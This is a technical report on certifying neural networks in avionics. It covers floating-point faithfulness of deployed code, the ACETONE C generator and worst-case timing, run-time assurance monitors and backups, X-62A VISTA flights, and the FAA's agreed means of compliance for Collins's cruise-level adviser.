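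Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) try to prove the error limit instead of assuming it. They use camera geometry to relate the aircraft's position to what appears in the image. For example, a runway of width W at distance Z is about FW/Z pixels wide, where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. If F is 4,000 and a 30-metre runway is between 1,000 and 1,100 metres away, its image is between 109 and 120 pixels wide. The image always gets narrower as the distance grows, so the widths at the two ends of the range are limits for every distance between them. Santa Cruz and Shoukry use a more general form of this property to design networks with certified limits on their errors.

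The method gives engineers a partial specification of a runway in pixels, but only for scenes that fit the geometric model. That model contains only the runway and the camera, so it does not cover a tree that hides a corner or a river that resembles a runway. An applicant could prove that the estimate is accurate when the runway is clearly visible, but would still need data to show how often it is.

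## Putting a trained network on an aircraft computer without changing its behaviour

Most of the proofs and test results for collision-avoidance networks, bearing estimators and runway detectors concern the trained model running on a workstation in a training framework such as Keras or PyTorch. An aircraft would run different code on a different processor. If that code gives different answers, the earlier evidence may not apply to it.

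The claim that the deployed code equals the model is probably the easiest to support of the four behind "proved safe". A frozen network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and engineers already know how to verify code of that kind. The difficulties come from details that the network's mathematical description leaves out.

### Where the answers change

Computers round most numbers. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 100 million, the gap is 8. Suppose a neuron has to add 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000:

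(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

On the first line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 to the nearest number it can store, which is 100,000,000, and the 1 disappears.

The numbers in a well-scaled network are closer to 1, where the gap between representable numbers is about 10⁻⁷, so reordering a sum usually changes the output very little. But a tiny change can matter when two options have almost the same score. If a collision-avoidance network's scores for "weak left" and "strong left" differ by 0.0000003, a change of 0.0000007 can reverse the advisory. Either turn may be acceptable at that point, but a proof that the network always advises one of them would no longer hold.

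Compression makes the largest changes. To save memory, engineers often store weights as 16-bit numbers or small integers, and an 8-bit integer can hold only values from −128 to 127. Compilers make subtler changes when they keep an intermediate result in a register with extra digits, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Graphics processors split a long sum among many small units and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition and so can change the rounding. Other differences are unrelated to rounding. According to an early paper in ETR's *Session des doctorants* (2021), a collection of work by French doctoral students, training tools may start a convolution from different corners of the image or pad its edges differently.

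Rounding can also break a mathematical property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic the function is monotonic, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x ≈ 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at 16, so when 1 is added to the larger x, the denominator is rounded up and grows by more than x did. A monotonicity proof like those for the bearing estimator could fail in the same way.

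According to Manino and colleagues, such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs that assume exact numbers. Proving properties of the C code directly would avoid the problem, but the tools are not ready. The researchers ran eight leading software verifiers on 912 programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools reached the right verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest.

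### Exact and approximate copies

An applicant could instead show that the installed model is close enough to the trained one for the earlier evidence to carry over. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, set out a method for this. The authors work at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. They start from an unambiguous description of the model, which ED-324 places between design and implementation. It leaves out anything that matters only for training, and it can fix more or less detail:

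| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations, on exact real numbers | Everything about computer arithmetic |
| SL1 | Also the number formats, and what happens when a result is too large for them | The order of operations |
| SL2 | Also the order of every operation, and the formulas that approximate functions such as the exponential | How the compiler and processor handle intermediate results |
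| SL3 | Also the registers, instructions and rounding | Nothing, because the outputs match bit for bit |

Copying a trained network exactly can take a lot of work, because engineers may have to reconstruct how one version of a training framework does its arithmetic, and the frameworks change often.

An approximate copy is acceptable if the model has some accuracy to spare. Suppose the requirements allow a largest error of R, the trained model's largest error on the test data is E, and the installed model's answers differ from the trained model's by at most ε. The installed model's error then cannot exceed E + ε, so the copy is good enough if

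ε ≤ R − E

Every other measure of accuracy gives its own tolerance, and the smallest one applies.

Valot and colleagues tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The strictest measure was R², the share of the variation in the true weights that the model explains. It had to be at least 0.83, and the trained model reached 0.841, which leaves a tolerance of 0.008 by their formula. They then ran the model in several number formats on 4,288 test samples.

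| Arithmetic | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point on a server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point, as C code on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
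| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

They repeated the exercise with a network that calculates the loads on a helicopter. Its outputs on the embedded processor also differed from the trained model's by at most 0.0000007, against a tolerance of 0.015.

The tolerance of 0.008 looks too large. It comes from a formula in which a difference of ε adds at most ε² + 2ε|B| to the mean squared error, where B is the model's average signed error. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in B, so the formula is right only if the copy shifts every answer the same way. In the worst case, the copy makes every existing error larger, and the average absolute error must replace |B|. This raises the value from 0.017 to 0.053 and cuts the tolerance to about 0.003. The 16-bit floating-point version then has little or no margin, but the 32-bit code still passes by a factor of several thousand.

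A more serious limitation is that ε comes from test inputs, and an untested input could produce a larger difference. Valot and colleagues leave a proven limit to future research. For small networks it should be feasible, because each 32-bit operation is off by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its result. If a neuron adds 50 products whose absolute values total 10, its error is at most about

50 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 10 = 3 × 10⁻⁵

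in whatever order the computer adds them. Bound propagation can carry such limits through the layers, although in a deep network the final limit may be too loose to help. A proof about the exact model then needs a margin larger than that limit.

The researchers described their networks in ONNX, a common exchange format that doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. They also had to adjust every exported file before a code generator would accept it, and somebody would have to check that the adjustments didn't change the model's behaviour. A working group is writing a stricter safety profile for ONNX with help from Toulouse researchers, according to ANITI's *Objectives of the chair*.

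Code that faithfully reproduces a model also reproduces its errors. The weight estimator's average error was 0.053 and its largest was 0.55, and the embedded code matches the estimate with the largest error to within 0.0000007.

### Changing the network to make it easier to copy

In a follow-up paper, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) required a bit-for-bit copy. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators rely on a pessimistic sum of the airframe, crew, fuel and payload weights. The new version of the network estimates the take-off weight from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The researchers assumed that the function needs level C. They required an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight and a running time below one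 millisecond.

Valot and colleagues made the task easier by changing the design of their network, an LSTM, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. The standard version uses exponentials, which are slow to compute, and ReLUs, whose outputs have no upper limit and could overflow. They replaced both with a function that leaves a number unchanged between two limits and returns the nearer limit if the number falls outside them. This also removes a source of discrepancies, because mathematical libraries approximate exponentials in slightly different ways. Choosing such functions before training probably takes less work than reproducing more difficult ones afterwards.

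The weights are stored in a separate data file, so engineers can retrain the network without changing the code. This saves work on the evidence about the software but not on the evidence about the model. The researchers ran the code on two existing avionics computers with different processors and compilers, and they consider it suitable for on-board alerting.

### ACETONE and the longest running time

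An authority needs to know a program's worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long it can take on a given processor, because a correct answer can be useless if it arrives late. Timing many runs does not establish this limit, because the slowest case may not be among them. Training frameworks are hard to analyse because they interpret the network's description and request memory while running.

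ACETONE avoids this by translating the network into plain C code in advance. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022), in *ACETONE*, presented it as a framework for safety-critical systems. The process has four steps:

1. ACETONE reads the network's layers and weights from a file.
2. It orders the layers so that each one runs after the layers that supply its input.
3. It writes C code for each layer, with fixed blocks of memory and loops that repeat a known number of times.
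4. Engineers compile the code, and a separate tool called OTAWA calculates the worst-case time from the loop counts and a model of the processor.

Reviewers can match each block of code to a layer in the network's description, which provides much of the traceability that DO-178C requires. This matching does not show what individual weights are for.

The paper in ETR's collection compared an early version with Keras2C, another generator of C code, on two types of ACAS Xu network.

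| | Six hidden layers of 50 neurons | Five hidden layers of 16 to 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, ACETONE | 0.37 ms | 0.80 ms |
| Average time, Keras2C | 0.02 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Worst-case limit for ACETONE, over 1,000 test inputs | 29 million cycles | 137 million cycles |
| Worst-case limit for Keras2C | None | None |
| Largest difference between ACETONE and Keras | 0 | 0.0046 |

By these figures, Keras2C was 18 to 25 times faster, though the paper describes it as slightly faster. The timing method was crude, and either tool is fast enough for a system that issues one advisory a second. The slower tool was more useful for certification because OTAWA could not analyse the Keras2C code, which calls library functions whose loop limits were unknown.

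The researchers could not explain the difference of 0.0046. Keras2C produced almost the same difference, so the cause may lie outside ACETONE. ONERA's public code repository, *ACETONE*, includes commands for repeating the comparison.

Later versions are much faster on convolutional networks. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) halved the measured times on average by rewriting convolutions as matrix multiplications. They reduced the times by 98% by arranging the matrices to suit the processor's caches (fast memory) and vector instructions. They describe the result as competitive with Keras2C and another tool, uTVM.

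In *A predictable SIMD library for GEMM routines*, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2024) used hand-written vector instructions to cut the time for matrix multiplication by up to 99% compared with unoptimised code. They did not need an optimising compiler, whose rearrangements make machine code hard to trace. They also derived formulas for how often the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. For the main routine, the formulas overestimate the number of fetches by 5% on average and by up to 13% in one awkward configuration. Making the code predictable reduced its speed by less than 5%.

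### Several cores and graphics processors

For a small network on a single core, existing software methods can handle most of the remaining work, at least up to level C. A runway detector is harder because it does far more arithmetic.

*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's layers among four cores. On an image network based on GoogLeNet, the calculated worst-case time fell by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles. Two early convolution layers account for 83% of the total, and the tool assigns whole layers to cores, so it could not split either one. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the calculated saving was 46%, but the measured saving was 31% because cores had to wait for one another to read data.

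Their measurements suggest that processing an image takes roughly a billion cycles in total, or about a second on a one-gigahertz processor. Daedalean's landing system processes six images a second.

The evidence on timing is also weaker than for a single core. OTAWA has no model of the chip on which Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran the code, so they calculated worst-case times for a different ARM chip. Cores that share memory can delay each other, and the researchers added a safety margin for this delay instead of analysing it. In one of ten runs, a layer took far longer than in the other nine, which shows why a few measurements cannot replace a calculated limit.

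Graphics processors would provide the speed, but *MultiVic* (2025) concludes that their timing is unpredictable because of how they execute programs and because their units compete for memory. It proposes a new multi-core chip with predictable timing instead. Redundancy adds to the computing load. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes one proposed safeguard, a vote among several different networks, all of which would have to finish before the deadline.

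According to Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, aviation is still moving from single-core to multi-core processors and is not ready for dedicated AI accelerators. ANITI lists predictable code for graphics processors and accelerators among its research aims. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) presents an accelerator with an open design, which could help an applicant examine the hardware under DO-254.

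Chip suppliers offer their own software for running networks, such as NXP's eIQ and Kalray's KaNN. In 2021, the ACETONE researchers judged in ETR's collection that a lot of work remained before anyone could calculate worst-case times for either. A supplier that calls its platform "certifiable" is stating an expectation that no authority has to share. An applicant would still need to determine the worst-case time for its own network on the exact chip, with the other cores busy, and compare the installed model's outputs with those of the trained one.

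## Run-time assurance: a trusted backup for a learned controller

Code that matches a trained network bit for bit also reproduces its mistakes, and neither proofs nor tests can rule out mistakes in large networks before flight. Run-time assurance is designed for a network that will sometimes be wrong. A simple program monitors the aircraft while the network controls it, and switches control to a conventional backup before the aircraft reaches a situation the backup could not handle. The monitor and the backup then need the strongest evidence, and engineers can develop both under existing standards.

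US Air Force F-16s already use this arrangement to guard against human error. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations to the FAA, cites the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as an example. The system warns a pilot who is about to fly into the ground and, if the pilot does not respond, takes control and flies the aircraft clear. The pilot is the untrusted part because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

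### The Simplex design and ASTM F3269

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the general design, called Simplex, in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on working equipment without endangering it. A complex controller does the job well, a simple one stands by, and decision logic switches between them. Simplex relies on safety often being much easier to achieve than good performance.

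The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269, first issued as ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the thinking behind its revision. The revised edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It surrounds the untrusted "complex function" with four trusted components:

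- The input manager checks sensor data before the other trusted components use them. It rejects impossible values, such as a heading of 400 degrees, and compares readings with one another.
- The safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- The switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.
- The recovery function is the backup. There can be several, in which case the monitor needs a rule for choosing among them.

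### How the monitor decides

Suppose a learned controller flies an uncrewed aircraft that must stay above 500 feet. The backup stops any descent by pulling up. If the aircraft is descending at v feet per second, the handover takes τ seconds, and the pull-up reduces the descent rate by a feet per second every second, then the height lost is

vτ + v²/(2a)

For v = 50 (3,000 feet per minute), τ = 2 and a = 10, the aircraft loses 100 + 125 = 225 feet, so the monitor would have to act at 725 feet. At twice the descent rate, it would have to act at 1,200 feet. A fixed altitude alarm would therefore come too late in a steep descent or interrupt many harmless shallow ones.

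The calculation also assumes that the network holds the descent steady during the handover, which nobody can guarantee. If the network can increase the descent rate by up to d feet per second every second, the backup can keep the aircraft above the floor only if its height h satisfies

h ≥ 500 + vτ + dτ²/2 + (v + dτ)²/(2a)

With d = 10, the aircraft could lose 120 feet during the handover and another 245 feet while pulling up, so the threshold rises to 865 feet. If the monitor switched at 725 feet instead, the aircraft could sink to 360 feet.

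The set of recoverable states contains every combination of height and descent rate that satisfies the inequality. The monitor must switch to the backup before the aircraft leaves this set, so τ must include the time between the monitor's checks. If the altimeter can read 50 feet too high, the threshold must be 50 feet higher.

In ASTM's terms, the 500-foot floor is a predefined bound, and the edge of the recoverable set is the trigger threshold. The backup flies the aircraft between the two. It may bring the aircraft back above the threshold and return control to the network, or keep flying safely by itself. If the aircraft drops below 500 feet, the run-time assurance system has failed.

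The monitor's threshold allows for the worst command the network could give, so the monitor does not have to judge whether commands are sensible, and engineers can retrain the network without recalculating the threshold. But the guarantee depends on the aircraft's performance. If ice halves the strength of the pull-up, the total altitude loss grows from 365 to 610 feet, and an aircraft that starts its recovery at 865 feet sinks to 255 feet. The assumptions may still not match the world, but they are now about how well an aircraft climbs, which engineers can measure in flight tests.

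ASTM has designers identify the states from which at least one backup can keep the aircraft safe and the states in which at least one monitor can detect trouble. The guarantee applies only to states in both sets, and the aircraft may use the system only in those states. Over hills missing from the terrain map, for example, a backup could still climb, but the monitor could not detect when the backup was needed.

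### Shared causes and the failure rate

Suppose the learned function makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, dangerous errors get through at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This would meet the target for a hazardous failure condition. Now suppose that a share β of the errors has a cause that also defeats the monitor. If the learned function's error rate is λ and the monitor misses a share m of the remaining errors, the rate becomes

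λ × (β + (1 − β) × m)

| Share of errors that defeat both | Share of the rest that the monitor misses | Dangerous errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

If 1% of the controller's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, a monitor that caught every other error would hardly improve the result. An applicant would gain more by looking for shared causes than by refining the monitor.

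A faulty sensor is an obvious shared cause of failure. If the altimeter sticks at 2,000 feet, a network that relies on it may keep the aircraft descending, and a monitor that reads the same altimeter will not detect the error. A range check would not help, because 2,000 feet is a possible altitude.

Designers can catch faulty sensor readings by checking them against each other over time. If the altimeter stays at 2,000 feet while another instrument shows a descent of 50 feet per second, one of them must be wrong. GPS receivers similarly compare signals from more satellites than they need to find their position. Designers can also give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar altimeter. Brat and Pai recommend that a condition that disables the observed function should not also disable the monitor or the backup.

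This independence is hard to achieve when both parts have to interpret the same scene. In the runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied, each of the three cameras has its own perception unit. The network they considered was trained on nearly 180,000 simulated images. Its average error score was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 on morning, afternoon and overcast images. If all three units use this network, they all get worse at night, and comparing their outputs may not reveal the decline.

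The backup can also fail unnoticed while it stands by. Suppose it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and mechanics test it every 100 hours. A failure then goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average, so the chance that the backup is unavailable when needed is about 5 × 10⁻⁴. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous errors per hour, half the rate of errors that the independent monitor misses.

### Where the monitor's miss rate comes from

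To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000, engineers would need to see it catch about 3,000 in a row. If the controller makes one such error every 10,000 flight hours, that would take about 30 million hours, the same number needed to demonstrate directly a rate of 10⁻⁷ missed errors per hour. Adding a monitor therefore does not reduce the flight hours needed if the evidence is purely statistical.

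Engineers can create artificial errors in a simulator, but these may be easier to catch than real ones. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Neogi, Young and Dill, 2022) acknowledges that it is difficult to assess how well measures such as run-time monitoring work, and proposes a concept of "assurance efficacy" to address this.

The altitude floor suggests a better approach, in which engineers prove that the threshold is high enough for every command the network could give, as long as the sensors and the backup work. The monitor would then miss a danger mainly because of failed equipment, wrong assumptions about the aircraft or mistakes in its code. Conventional safety assessment and development assurance already deal with such problems. This is the strongest argument for run-time assurance, but it applies only when engineers can express the danger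 in a few measurable quantities.

### Tasks without a simple backup

The altitude floor is easy to protect because climbing is nearly always safe. Landing is harder because the aircraft has to approach the ground. Suppose it descends at 10 feet per second and the backup pulls up to abandon the landing. With the same two-second handover and the same worst-case network, the backup needs 85 feet to avoid touching the ground. Below that height, for about the last eight seconds of the approach, the monitor could not guarantee a safe recovery.

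With a faster handover of 0.2 seconds, the backup needs less than 10 feet. Designers can also limit how sharply the network may lower the nose. But the monitor still needs the runway's position, which may be what the learned function is there to find. Once the aircraft is on the runway and slowing down, it may be unable to take off again, so a backup would have to steer it by some other means.

AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, has asked whether Simplex monitors can work for all machine-learning applications, even very complex ones, and under what conditions they cannot. Designers answer that a backup does not have to complete the task. Brat and Pai allow it to provide a reduced but safe service. For instance, a drone that loses its learned route planner could climb and circle. This answer works if the system can reach a safe state, which is a good reason to choose applications where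 it can.

ASTM also allows a person to act as the backup, but people take longer to respond. If a pilot needs eight seconds to take over in the altitude-floor example, the threshold for a steady descent of 50 feet per second rises from 725 to 1,025 feet.

Relying on pilots may also conflict with the reason for automating. In a study for NASA and the FAA, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) considered a hypothetical electric air taxi. Highly automated software flies the aircraft, and the backup is a simpler control mode for expert pilots. Peterson and colleagues expect operators to replace these experts with minimally trained pilots over time. The backup would then no longer be adequate, so by that point the advanced software would need stronger evidence, or the aircraft would need a more capable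 backup.

### The risk of needless takeovers

A conservative monitor will sometimes take control when nothing is wrong. A sudden pull-up could surprise the crew or put the aircraft in the path of another aircraft. If needless takeovers happen once every 100 hours and one in 10,000 leads to an accident, they cause accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the rate at which the independent monitor lets dangerous errors through.

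ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the network and the backup. In the altitude-floor example, the monitor could wait until the aircraft is 200 feet above the threshold before returning control to the network. The standard also requires that switching cause no harmful jolts. Brat and Pai suggest that more false alarms may be tolerable when the function is more critical, which makes sense if the takeover is harmless.

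In the runway-alignment system, each perception unit has a filter that rejects unfamiliar images, and the network produces no output when an image is rejected. Paul and colleagues classify the loss of steering data from all three units as catastrophic, just like misleading data. Stricter filters would therefore replace one catastrophic failure with another unless the aircraft had a different way to steer. Safety Nets avoid this problem in collision avoidance because engineers find and correct the network's errors before flight, but the method requires a finite table of correct answers.

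### The X-62A VISTA

The most prominent flights of learned controllers with a trusted backup were on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded their AI software into the aircraft in early December 2022 and made several flights over a few days. The agents had previously flown simulated dogfights. DefenseScoop (2024), citing a Department of Defense update, reported that the team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, including dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

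The team approached the riskier manoeuvres gradually. It began with defensive flying and went on to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

An automatic "safety trip system" and the safety pilots on board could each intervene. The pilots never needed to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. The trip system may still have acted, since an automatic safeguard can make a pilot's intervention unnecessary.

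Even 21 flights without a takeover would show only, at 95% confidence, that a takeover is needed on no more than 13% of flights. The flights also tested different versions of the software, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code during the test program, according to the U.S. Air Force. The flights therefore provide little evidence about the reliability of any one agent.

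They provide better evidence that the architecture is useful for testing. An official told AFRL that the trip system let the team update an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. The trusted safeguards could stay the same while the agents changed.

The Air Force continued this work in April 2026 with two test programmes, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS. Chase Kohler of the 412th Test Wing says that in HAVE HEAT, AI agents used live infrared sensor data to direct the aircraft towards airborne targets. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that they completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. HAVE HOLIDAYS tested improved safety protocols. ExecutiveGov reports the tests were meant to show that the aircraft could follow AI commands without exceeding operational limits set by its users.

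NASA has tried the approach on small uncrewed aircraft intended for use in cities. Ancel (2024) describes a system that runs independently of the unassured autopilot, assesses risk during flight, and can start an emergency procedure automatically or through a pilot. This use is closer to civil aviation than a dogfight is, although a small drone is much easier to operate safely than an aircraft with passengers.

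### Why permission to fly is not a type certificate

The US armed forces decide for themselves whether their aircraft are fit to fly, so the X-62A did not need a civil type certificate. Their authorities can accept risks for the sake of a mission. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) explains that military aircraft differ from civil aircraft in their objectives, the threats they face and their certification frameworks. Military work on rules for AI also lagged behind civil work at the time. A military clearance therefore does not show that a system meets civil requirements, or that the military has solved how to certify AI.

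Civil authorities also allow experimental flights. The FAA can issue an experimental certificate to a single aircraft for research and development before anyone has shown that its design meets the airworthiness requirements. To protect the public, the FAA restricts how and where the aircraft flies, and the operator may not carry paying passengers.

A type certificate covers a design from which a manufacturer may build hundreds of aircraft for ordinary crews to fly over cities, so the applicant must show that the design meets every applicable requirement. The X-62A had test pilots ready to intervene and an organisation watching each flight, but an airline could not provide either safeguard permanently. Experimental flights can still supply evidence for certification if the applicant records exactly which software flew and shows that the conditions resemble those in service.

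### How far the learned part's level can fall

Run-time assurance would save the most effort if the learned function needed no development assurance. ASTM comes close to this position, with a standard that allows functions that have not gone through accepted processes such as DO-178C. The assurance level for the monitor, switch and backup depends on the hazard that a failure of the complex function would create. But ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture prevents this from affecting safety.

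Brat and Pai argue that a backup does not relieve the applicant of assurance duties for the learned function, because the applicant must show that the whole system is safe, and the two parts might interact in unforeseen ways. They also ask how anyone could tell whether a complex function is poor, as ASTM's warning requires, without assessing it. This point is convincing because the figure of 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per hour depended on an assumed error rate for the learned function, which the applicant would have to justify. Even a claim of 10⁻⁴ per hour needs about 30,000 hours without a dangerous error.

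If a failure condition is catastrophic and one of two independent parts meets level A, ARP4754 allows the other to drop to level C, but no lower. For a hazardous condition, the levels are B and D. A learned controller could therefore drop two levels if its monitor, switch and backup met the higher level and the applicant could show that they were independent of the controller. The shared causes described above could defeat that claim of independence.

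Run-time assurance may save little work at first approval. For their air taxi, Peterson and colleagues counted 848 software assurance activities with it and 880 without it, a reduction of less than 4%. The monitor and switch are extra software that needs strong assurance, and this added work offsets much of what the architecture saves elsewhere. Peterson and colleagues expect the main benefit to come later, when developers can update the advanced software and leave the trusted parts alone.

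The FAA has supported research on run-time assurance but has not settled how much credit an applicant can claim for it. *Technical Discipline*, an FAA page about the agency's machine-learning work, states that assurance of machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and plans for introducing AI but does not specify a reduced DAL for a monitored network.

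The FAA-sponsored study *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) also leaves the question open. Between September 2021 and September 2024, it evaluated current verification methods and newer approaches, including run-time assurance and contingency management (planning how a system should respond when something goes wrong). It found great potential in applications such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but concluded that developers need better ways to manage the uncertainty in learned models. It recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI, along with more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The work ended before the 2025 ballot on the joint machine-learning standard.

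EASA has been more restrictive, initially excluding machine learning at levels A and B. Its latest draft allows a technical system to oversee a highly autonomous one, but an applicant would have to agree with EASA on whether a monitor and backup justify a lower level for the network. Even if EASA accepted the two-level reduction in ARP4754, a learned function with catastrophic failure conditions would still need level C, so the problems with tracing and structural coverage would remain.

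## The cruise-level adviser and the first agreed means of compliance

The FAA has not yet decided how to treat run-time assurance, but it has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that one neural network complies with the airworthiness rules. The function, Recommended Cruise Level, suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, and its mistakes would do little harm.

### A network in place of a slow calculation

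An airliner's most fuel-efficient altitude depends largely on its weight. At a given Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), the best air pressure for cruising is roughly proportional to the weight. Pressure at cruising height falls by about 1% for every 200 feet of climb, so an aircraft that has burned off 10% of its weight should fly about 2,200 feet higher. Wind, temperature and the remaining distance also matter, so a full calculation may have to compare many possible flights.

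Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins used a compact neural network instead of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the function offered pilots nothing new. Collins chose it to test the certification path and worked with the FAA for more than a year.

The function is at level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides. If the network suggests too low an altitude, the aircraft wastes fuel. Too high an altitude would be more serious, because an aircraft near its ceiling has little margin above a stall. But the pilot has to accept the suggestion before the aircraft climbs, can compare it with the aircraft's performance limits, and usually needs clearance from air traffic control. A wrong suggestion therefore mostly wastes fuel and takes some of the crew's attention, which fits the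 definition of a minor failure condition.

As with runway guidance, the level could rise if a later version sent the altitude straight to the autopilot, or if pilots stopped checking it.

### What Collins submitted

When the FAA's guidance does not answer a question about a project, the agency and the applicant can work out an answer in an issue paper. Collins started the process with a white paper that covered:

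- the network's architecture, its intended use and its operational design domain (ODD)
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy, reliability and the advisory function

The FAA then approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which records how such evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements. It appears to be the first publicly known means of compliance for an airborne neural network. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements, even though the network was only a small part of the software.

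Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, give no figures for the network's size, its training data or its accuracy. Outsiders therefore know what kinds of evidence the FAA accepted but not how strong that evidence had to be.

Test results could be enough because the software is level D. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) goes through the objectives of DO-178C one by one. In its workflow, engineers write the network's requirements in ordinary language, and these count as the high-level requirements. They then train and freeze the network, and the frozen network counts as the low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace a weight to its purpose, and the program only has to pass tests against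 the written requirements.

DO-178C also lets developers keep a program's settings in a separate data file. If that file held a network's weights, the developers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from it, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for large networks. This could be a problem for designs like the helicopter weight estimator, which keeps its weights in a separate file.

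### From an agreement to an approved product

The issue paper settles what Collins has to show, but does not establish that a product has met those terms. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders (TSOs), which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. A manufacturer needs the FAA's authorisation to produce equipment under a TSO, and installing that equipment in an aircraft requires further approval.

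As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of either approval for equipment containing the cruise-level network. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms, and Ford told the panel that Collins had proved it could be done. The public record does not fully support either statement, because it shows an agreed method but no product approved using it.

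The agreement is also of limited use to other companies, because an applicant with a similar function can see that agreement is possible but not what accuracy the FAA required. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the FAA and EASA to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI and to accept each other's findings where possible. If the regulators don't accept each other's findings, a manufacturer may have to get the same network approved twice.

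### Experience before general rules

The FAA deliberately works case by case. In July 2024, its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* argued that a single guideline might not suit every application, because the applications vary widely and there is little experience with them. The agency wants to learn from real projects first, starting where errors matter least, and then write general guidance. It planned to turn several issue papers into position papers on particular uses in early 2026, and later into advisory circulars, for which it gave no date. EASA, by contrast, published its objectives first and then applied them to projects through special conditions.

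The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for trained networks, because they concern what equipment does rather than how engineers built it. But it does not think the existing methods of showing compliance are adequate, because it is difficult to trace a network's weights to requirements.

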